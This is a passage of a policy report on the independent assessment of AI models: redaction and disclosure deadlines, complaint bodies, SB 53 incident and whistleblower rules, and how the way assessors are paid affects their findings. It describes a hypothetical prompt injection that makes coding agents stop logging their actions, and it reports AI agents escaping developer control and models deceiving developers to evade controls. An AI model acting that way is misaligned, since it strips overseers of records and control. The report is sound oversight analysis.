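2. The company marks each passage it wants to remove and gives a reason. Acceptable reasons are serious misuse, a genuine trade secret, personal details or a legal duty. The published report shows where the gap is and gives the reason in general terms.
3. If the assessor disagrees, a neutral reviewer reads the passage and decides within a week. The two sides choose this person before the work starts, and neither can dismiss the reviewer alone.
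4. The report records how many removals the company requested, how many the reviewer allowed, and any serious disagreement that remains. The assessor may add how far the gaps weaken its conclusions.
5. Every removed passage has a release date.

Parts of this already exist. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, but they have to describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. The Financial Express article proposes an independent reviewer with security expertise and a record of material disagreements. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce cover much of the fourth step. The neutral reviewer is missing, and companies will probably resist it most because it would let an outsider make the final decision about their secrets, although they accept something similar whenever they sign a contract with an arbitration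 clause.

Software security offers the best precedent for release dates. Researchers who find a flaw in a program customarily tell its maker in private, then publish after a deadline. These deadlines are getting shorter because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. From January 2027, Anthropic will disclose serious flaws that it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days, down from 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will publish full technical details 30 days after a repair becomes available. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero, Google's security team, has a stricter policy. It will publish after 60 days from February 2027 and after 30 from January 2028, whether or not the maker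 has repaired the flaw. An assessor could set similar deadlines for AI developers, which already set them for other software makers.

### A report that contains a usable exploit

Suppose an assessor is testing a company's unreleased coding agent. The assessor discovers that a short text hidden in a web page makes the agent stop recording its own actions. The text also works on a rival's agent, which thousands of businesses use. An approved engineer tells the assessor that a colleague noticed the problem in May and nobody followed up. The assessor sends its draft to the company on 1 March and privately warns the rival the same day.

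The company asks for three removals. The first is the text of the exploit, and nobody disputes removing it, since an attacker could copy it from the page. The second is a sentence revealing that the rival's agent has the same weakness. The assessor wants to keep it because the rival's customers are at risk now. The neutral reviewer removes the rival's name but adds a warning that some coding agents can lose their logs when they read untrusted pages, and that businesses should keep a separate record. Customers can act on that warning without seeing the exploit, and it gives an attacker only a general idea of where to look.

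The third removal the company wants is the remark about May. It argues that the remark came from a private conversation and that it has not confirmed it. Under Apollo's terms, the assessor would have to find other evidence or publish only that the company declined to confirm the remark. In this case, the assessor finds the colleague's original error report, marked closed, among the records it may read. The reviewer keeps the sentence because it would not help anyone carry out an attack and the company's only reason for cutting it is embarrassment.

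The company repairs its agent on 20 March, the assessor confirms the repair, and the report comes out on 27 March without the text of the exploit. That text is due for release on 30 May, 90 days after the draft. Until then, two other research groups may run the exploit under supervision on the company's premises to check that the repair holds against variations of it.

On 30 May the rival still has not fixed its product. Project Zero would publish anyway. That is defensible for ordinary software, where a deadline pushes the maker to issue a patch. It is less defensible for AI models, because retraining may take longer than a patch and may not fully work, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. It is better to treat the finding and the exploit separately. The reviewer may delay publishing the exploit for another 30 days if it publishes its reasons, but on the original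 date it still names the rival and discloses that the rival's agent remains vulnerable. Otherwise a company could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

CAISI has had the full report since March under a promise of confidentiality, so a journalist who requested it in April would probably not have received it. Once the assessor publishes the exploit, the company is no longer keeping that part of the report private, and CAISI loses its main ground for withholding that part.

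## Who can complain, and who hears a complaint against the board?

After the break-in, the hospital could complain about the company or about the board. It might complain that the company never carried out the closer monitoring it had promised. The board can reasonably decide that complaint, much as Meta's Oversight Board decides appeals from Facebook and Instagram users. The hospital might also complain that board members ignored a test result or that one of them owned shares in the company. Someone else has to decide that complaint, since the members would otherwise be judging themselves.

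A private board's founding documents could provide for both like this:

| Question | Complaint to the board about the company | Complaint about the board |
|---|---|---|
| Who may file? | Anyone the model has harmed or may harm, outside assessors, and the company's staff and contractors | The same people, and the company if the board refuses clearance |
| Time limit | None while the model is in use | Six months after the board publishes its decision |
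| Reasons | A written answer to every complaint it rejects | A published decision |
| Remedy | New tests, new conditions or withdrawal of clearance | A fresh decision by other members, or removal of a member |
| Appeal | To whoever hears complaints about the board | To an arbitrator or a court |

The six months start at publication because outsiders cannot object to a clearance they have not heard of. The company also needs a right to complain, especially under a body like SAFA, which was founded by rivals who might benefit from a refusal.

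### A regulator for the press, and an auditor for the regulator

British newspapers have regulated themselves since 1953 and have twice replaced the body that hears complaints about them. In 2009 the second body, the Press Complaints Commission, looked into allegations that journalists at the *News of the World* had hacked people's phones, and largely accepted the newspaper's assurances. It withdrew its report in July 2011, after the public learned that the paper had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl.

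The government then set up a public inquiry under a judge, Sir Brian Leveson. His 2012 report recommended that the press continue to regulate itself through a body independent of both publishers and ministers. He also wanted a separate auditor to check periodically that the regulator met published criteria. The commission had failed for years, and nobody outside the industry had been responsible for checking it. A separate auditor would also keep the state out of editorial decisions, because it would examine the regulator's constitution and procedures, not newspaper articles.

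A royal charter created that auditor, the Press Recognition Panel, which began work in 2014. Only one of the two current press regulators has submitted to its audit.

| | Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) | Impress |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Most national newspapers, and many local papers and magazines | Mostly small local and online publications |
| Main source of money | Its member publishers | A charitable trust |
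| Recognition | Has never applied | Recognised since October 2016 |
| Largest possible fine | £1 million | 1% of turnover, up to £1 million |

IPSO takes complaints from people whom an article directly affects, from groups that represent them if the matter is serious enough, and from anyone if the complaint is about accuracy. The usual limit is four months after publication, or 12 months if the article is still online. The newspaper normally gets up to 28 days to settle the complaint itself. If the newspaper fails to settle it, a committee decides and publishes its reasons. The committee can make the newspaper print a correction or the ruling, and can decide where it appears, but cannot award compensation.

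A complainant who loses has 14 days to ask an independent reviewer to look at how IPSO handled the case. The reviewer can send a badly handled complaint back to the committee, but cannot overrule the committee's judgement. Complainants can also seek judicial review, which the courts extended to some private regulators in *Datafin*. The High Court dismissed one such challenge to IPSO in 2018.

IPSO received about 30,000 complaints in 2020 and upheld well under 1% of them. That rate overstates how harsh IPSO is on complainants, because many complaints fall outside its rules, newspapers settle others, and thousands of people may complain about one article. A column by Jeremy Clarkson about the Duchess of Sussex in *The Sun* in December 2022 drew more than 25,000 complaints. IPSO took up complaints from two women's organisations, ruled in 2023 that the column was sexist, and made the newspaper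 publish a summary of the ruling. The success rate was tiny as a share of all the complaints about the column, even though the complainants won on an important point.

IPSO's record on fines is harder to explain away. It can fine a publisher only after a formal investigation into serious and systemic failings. It opened no such investigation in its first ten years, so it fined nobody. Impress does not appear to have used its power to fine either, but it receives far fewer complaints and has no large newspaper as a member.

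The Press Recognition Panel reviews Impress every few years and can withdraw its recognition, but it does not hear appeals from individual complainants. It has no power over IPSO, whose members regard the charter as a step towards state control. IPSO chose its own outside reviewers, two retired senior civil servants who reported in 2016 and 2023 and were broadly favourable. Parliament passed a law to encourage recognition, under which a publisher outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay both sides' legal costs even when it won a case. No government brought that law into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

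Leveson's auditor therefore examines the small regulator but not the large one. AI companies could ignore an auditor for SAFA just as easily unless its approval gave them something they wanted, such as access to government contracts.

### How outsiders can overrule ICANN

ICANN offers two ways to challenge its decisions. One is a reconsideration request, in which anyone materially affected by a decision can argue that ICANN broke its own policies, overlooked important information or relied on false information. Requests are normally due within 30 days. A committee of ICANN's directors makes a recommendation, and the full board decides and gives reasons. The process is inexpensive and fairly quick, but the board often has to judge its own earlier decision. DotMusic used this process after it failed to get the documents behind ICANN's consultancy report.

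The Independent Review Process takes the dispute to outside arbitrators, normally three, who decide whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. Under interim rules from 2018, claimants had to file within 120 days of learning of the harm and no more than 12 months after the decision.

The first case to reach a ruling led ICANN's board to reverse its rejection of an application. ICM Registry, a Florida company, wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. In 2005 the board accepted that ICM's application met its criteria, but it rejected the application in 2007 after several governments objected. ICM began its challenge in June 2008. In February 2010 the arbitrators held by two votes to one that the board had not applied its documented policy neutrally and fairly. They also held that their ruling did not bind ICANN, but the board reconsidered and approved .xxx in March 2011.

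The arbitration took about 20 months and cost nearly half a million dollars in arbitrators' and administrative fees, not counting lawyers' fees. ICANN had to pay the arbitrators' and administrative fees because it lost. Since 2016 its bylaws have made the arbitrators' decisions binding and required ICANN to pay the cost of running the process in most cases, though claimants still usually pay their own lawyers.

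An AI review board could adopt this procedure in its bylaws without any new law. It would suit a developer whose model the board refused to clear, since a company with that much at stake can afford lawyers. The hospital might not be able to afford them. Also, 20 months is a long time to leave a dangerous model in use. The arbitrators would need power to suspend a clearance while they heard the case, and the board or its founders would have to cover the costs of complainants with a serious case and little money.

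### Cheap complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act provides a cheaper procedure for many more disputes. If a platform such as TikTok removes a post, or refuses to remove one that someone has reported, the people affected can first complain to the platform, which must accept complaints for at least six months after its decision. They can also take the dispute to a dispute-settlement body of their choice, as long as a national regulator has certified it.

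To be certified, a body has to be financially independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its staff in a way that does not depend on who wins. Certification lasts at most five years, and the regulator can revoke it earlier. Each year the body must report how many disputes it received, how they ended, how long they took and what difficulties it had. It normally has 90 days to decide a case, or up to 180 if the case is very complex.

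Users pay little or nothing. A platform that loses must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses, while a user who loses normally owes the platform nothing. A body that wants more cases therefore has some reason to please users, whereas an assessor hired by an AI company is under pressure to please the company.

The decisions do not bind the platform, which must cooperate in good faith but can leave a post down after losing. According to the European Commission, the certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. That is not the error rate for all platform decisions, because people contest the ones that seem worst to them, and some bodies find for the user by default if the platform does not supply the post. The figures also do not measure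 how often platforms followed the rulings.

Certification could solve part of the problem, because a regulator would check the independence of whoever hears complaints about a private AI board. The rest of the model is harder to apply, because a user can show the dispute-settlement body the disputed post, while the hospital would be arguing about test results it has probably never seen.

### California's channel for incident reports

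The people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer, and outsiders may notice a danger only once it has reached them. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

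SB 53 gives outsiders and insiders different ways to report a danger. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer or any member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency-services office. The report must include the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially.

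Four kinds of incident qualify:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
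- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The break-in at the hospital would qualify if the developer lost control of the model and a patient came to harm. If the model only copied patients' records, the break-in probably would not qualify, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes.

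The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The emergency-services office must review developers' reports and "may" review reports from the public. SB 53 sets no deadline for the hospital to report, but gives it no right to an answer, to reasons or to an appeal. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. CalMatters (2025) describes critics who object that the law leaves out harms such as discrimination and disinformation, and AI systems that governments use to score people.

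None of this creates a way to complain about a private review board. The hospital could mention the board's mistakes in its report, but the office could do nothing to the board.

### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

SB 53's special whistleblower protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. An outside assessor's staff are not covered employees either, because they do not work for the developer. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes the protection more broadly, as covering whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks".

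The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. Most insiders will find the second easier to establish, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework, whether or not anyone is in danger.

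SB 53's protection also depends on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside assessors, journalists, or private review boards.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses. This exception is a modest safeguard against people judging complaints about themselves. It would apply if an employee accused the directors on a company's safety committee,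 but the law does not name anyone outside the company to take over the complaint.

Suppose an engineer responsible for monitoring tells her manager in March that the company has ignored its safety framework, and in April the company dismisses her for using an unapproved messaging app. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Meanwhile, she can ask a court for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from speaking up. Any such order stays in force if the company appeals. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

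The National Law Review notes that employees can bring such suits themselves, but cannot sue over a developer's violations of SB 53's other rules. The right to sue is probably the law's most useful feature for insiders, because it does not depend on the Attorney General deciding to act.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation.

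CNBC (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI gave him this reason only orally and without details, and added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he also wrote that he thought the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

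Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account of the investigation. After The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni said its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as the suspected source. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear.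 A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

METR had contracted Greenblatt for the Hugging Face investigation and later hired him. He denied leaking anything to The Information. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. All three researchers denied giving confidential information to anyone outside.

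OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full a statement of 9 October in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with the outside group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

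The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and nobody outside the company has examined its investigation. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, largely sides with the researchers but accepts that an employer may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details. An independent complaints body could have read the evidence privately and published a conclusion. The researchers instead addressed a letter to OpenAI's directors and internal safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, and the company's research leaders replied publicly.

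SB 53 might have protected their warnings inside the company. Balesni said he had raised his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. A court would ask whether he and Korbak were covered employees, whether each recipient was on the law's list, and whether the danger they described was serious and specific enough. If all three conditions were met and the warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to meet the higher standard of proof. SB 53 probably would not protect their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because neither is a listed recipient.

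The dismissals may deter other employees, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* quotes the letter as saying that such abrupt terminations "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". These are the researchers' own reports of what colleagues think, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested them. Still, an employee who doesn't know which conversation got a colleague fired may decide to avoid all such conversations.

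The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The terms OpenAI announced in November partly do this, but they do so by letting Apollo talk freely only with approved employees. Anthropic chose a broader rule for METR, telling staff to share information except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. This rule is easier for employees to follow because it depends on what they say rather than on whether the company has approved them to speak.

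Employees can also go to the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta said OpenAI had not answered his office's detailed questions about the attack and similar incidents, and that his office invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. The Attorney General is on SB 53's list, so the law would protect a covered employee who came forward with reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a violation or a catastrophic danger. That protection would not apply if she gave the same facts to an assessor working on site. California could extend it by adding outside assessors and review boards to the list, provided they agree to keep trade secrets confidential.

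## Who pays for the reviewers, and does it change what they find?

Publication rules and complaint procedures do little good if the reviewer has already softened its findings. A reviewer paid by the company it reviews has several conflicts of interest, and a rule that removes one may leave the others.

- Dependence on fees. A small assessor may not survive the loss of its largest client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that it overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.
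- Repeat business. Even if the company pays a fixed fee in advance, a harsh report may cost the assessor the next contract.
- Shares and credits. Assessors who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it, sometimes because they aren't yet allowed to sell. Free use of the company's models is also worth money, and the company can end it.
- Movement of staff. A reviewer who hopes to work for the company next year has a reason to be agreeable now.
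- Appointment. A company that picks its reviewer can pick a lenient one, even if someone else pays the bill. Reviewers who want work then have a reason to become known for leniency.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that such conflicts change findings comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

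Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At 233 of these, chosen at random, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
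2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

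The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges made surprise checks at some of those plants too. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

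About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant slightly exceeded a limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty, so an honest report on an AI model may change much less if, as under the White House Accord, nobody can punish the company for the findings.

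The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether pooled funding works by itself, because the researchers applied the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant could still choose its auditor, it could pick a lenient one even if the fee came from a pool. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe.

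AI also has no equivalent of the colleges' second reading. Pollution has a true level that another team can measure, but in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that AI test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A second team could repeat an assessor's tests and catch invented results, but an assessor who wanted to please a client could more easily choose tests the model was likely to pass, so a re-check would also have to examine the choice of tests.

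### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

Rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their bonds, and the issuer of a bond usually pays for its rating. For corporate bonds, Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

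Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that suggest the same problem. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex debt-backed securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

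Nobody randomly assigned these payment systems, so other differences between agencies may explain part of the results. Investors can also have their own reasons to want a particular rating. But the comparisons all point the same way despite differing in method and period, so coincidence is unlikely.

Reforms have mostly let issuers keep choosing their rating agencies. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay up front, so an issuer could no longer withhold the fee until it saw the result. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new structured securities. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never adopted it.

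### Commercial ethics boards

An institutional review board decides whether a medical study treats its human subjects acceptably. Many boards belong to universities, but commercial ones review studies for a fee, and a study's sponsor can choose among them. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, began an undercover test of three commercial boards. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a medical company, forged a doctor's licence, and proposed to test a fictitious device for helping women heal after surgery.

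One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, describing it in the minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device, and nobody checked the agency's online database. The other two boards objected. An employee of one called the proposal "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

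The investigators also set up a fake review board, run by people with no medical expertise. It used a mailbox as its office and ran advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve another site for a trial involving invasive surgery.

The board that approved the device was Coast IRB of Colorado. Koustas (2009), in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*, reports that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's authority, and it soon closed. Congressman Bart Stupak accused Coast of caring more about its "financial bottom-line" than patients' lives. According to Medical Device Daily, Coast replied that the investigators had committed fraud to deceive it and that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm.

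The test cannot show that fees caused the approval, because GAO chose boards with light paperwork, tried only three, and did not test university boards for comparison. All three were commercial, and two still objected. But a sponsor needs only one approval, so if it can choose its board, it can get past two careful boards by finding a careless one. An AI company that can pick any assessor for the Accord's external review has the same advantage.

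In 2023, GAO found that commercial boards' share of reviews of new-drug research had grown from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. It also found that federal agencies inspected few boards, and it recommended that the agencies work out how to measure whether boards protect people. Fourteen years after the undercover test, regulators still had no agreed way to tell whether commercial boards did a worse job than university boards.

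### How AI assessors support themselves

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the field needs "a viable business model". The main assessors have chosen different business models.

METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding programme run from TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. In its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR sought funding for 2026 and estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million, or about $15 million in all.

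Some philanthropic money has indirect ties to the laboratories. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences and once ran Google, also invested in that round. A ban on donations from a company's employees does not cover its investors. There is no sign that either man has influenced METR's findings, and one donor among many has less power than a dominant client. Still, a donor with a large stake in a laboratory has an interest in what METR concludes about it, and METR's readers should know that.

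METR says it receives free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use, from providers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so much of its work would become more expensive if a company stopped providing them. The companies probably have more influence through access to their unreleased models than through tokens, because METR could ask another donor to pay for tokens, but only OpenAI can let it test an unreleased OpenAI model.

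Apollo Research takes the opposite view and generally asks clients to pay the market price, because it believes evaluators deserve fair pay, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and, apart from its fees, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of that company's evaluation. These rules address shareholdings and the most direct pressure from fees, but a client that dislikes a report can still decline to hire Apollo again.

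In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Goodfire, which OpenAI also chose as an assessor in November, is a for-profit start-up too. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and owns part of it. That stake gives OpenAI a reason to restrict what Goodfire sees, though it gives Goodfire no obvious reason to be lenient towards OpenAI.

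A reviewer's ownership can also change after it is appointed. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the institute, which later became CAISI, chose Scale AI in February 2025 as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. Scale mainly sold training data to AI developers, so it already depended on the companies whose models it might assess. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. A contract with an assessor should therefore let the other party reconsider the appointment if the assessor's ownership changes.

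Traditional auditing firms are also entering the market. Desai (2026) heads a firm that sells AI assurance, and her opinion article *Schellman CEO* warns about assessors who review safety controls they helped design. Her firm would benefit from the accreditation she recommends, but the warning is sound because such assessors would have to criticise their own work, whoever paid the fee.

### What happens when companies pool their fees

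Suppose the assessor in the hospital example earns $2 million a year, $1.2 million of it from company A, the model's developer. If A drops the assessor after a harsh report, the assessor loses 60% of its income.

Now suppose that A and its competitors instead put $10 million a year into a pool, of which A contributes $4 million. The pool pays the assessor the same $2 million for the same work. How much A can still threaten depends on the pool's other rules:

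| Arrangement | What company A can do | Income the assessor could lose |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses and pays | Hire someone else | $1.2 million (60%) |
| The pool pays, but A chooses | Have the pool pay someone else | $1.2 million (60%) |
| A third party assigns, and companies may leave the pool | Leave and take its contribution away | $800,000 (40%) |
| A third party assigns, and companies must pay | Lobby whoever runs the pool | Nothing directly |

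The third row assumes that the pool would cut every assessor's pay by the same 40% if A left. A could no longer punish this assessor alone, but the whole system would still depend heavily on A. SAFA could have the same problem if its three founders paid equal shares and could leave freely, because each could then take away a third of the budget.

In the second row, pooling the money achieves nothing for this assessor, because Company A still decides who gets the work even though it no longer pays the assessor directly.

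### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A levy paid into a pool | Dependence on one client's fees | The company's choice of assessor, unless someone else assigns it |
| Assignment by a third party | The company's ability to look for a lenient assessor | The company's control over access |
| Rotation | The value of keeping one client happy for years | The need to attract the next client |
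| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job at the company | Shares that staff already own |
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of a conflict | The conflict itself |

Assigning reviewers, rather than letting companies choose them, probably matters most, because it also weakens the pressure to win repeat business. But it needs an adequate budget. In England, Public Sector Audit Appointments chooses the auditors of most local councils and sets their fees. Those councils cannot look for a lenient auditor, but only 9% of the audits for 2020–21 met their deadline. An official review in 2020 had already judged the fees at least 25% too low, although a shortage of auditors and stricter standards also contributed to the delays. Gujarat's experiment avoided this problem by setting the fee high enough to cover the work.

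Rotation has a weaker record. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors filed the false reports, so rotation wasn't enough there. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Another drawback is that each new auditor must learn the client's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where that takes a long time. It surely would at a frontier laboratory, so two or three years might be a reasonable term.

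Cooling-off periods deal with staff who move between reviewers and the companies they review. Since 2002, US law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a public company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers recently worked on its audit at that firm. For AI, the more useful rule would protect assessors' judgement by making them wait a year after reviewing a company before taking a job there. OpenAI's waiting periods before an assessor joins a rival mainly protect OpenAI's secrets. California's AB 1405 also contains independence rules for AI auditors.

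Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but it is easy to overrate. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. Professional assessors may behave differently from players in a laboratory game because they have reputations to protect, but disclosure cannot replace the other measures. It works best when someone who reads it can reject the assessor.

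A private board could combine assigned assessors, a levy and re-checks without waiting for a law. SAFA's members could agree to pay in proportion to their spending on computing power, give two years' notice before leaving, and accept the assessor assigned to them. A large advance payment, like the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, would also protect the budget for as long as the money lasted.

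### Can an independent reviewer know enough?

AI companies could argue, with some truth, that people with no ties to the industry may be unable to judge it. METR's founder, Beth Barnes (who posts as elizabethbarnes), writes that companies' arguments about safety increasingly depend on the details of how they trained their models. METR therefore has to compete with the laboratories to hire people who might otherwise work there. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. GAO's fake ethics board, which had no ties to the medical industry, did not know how to review a study.

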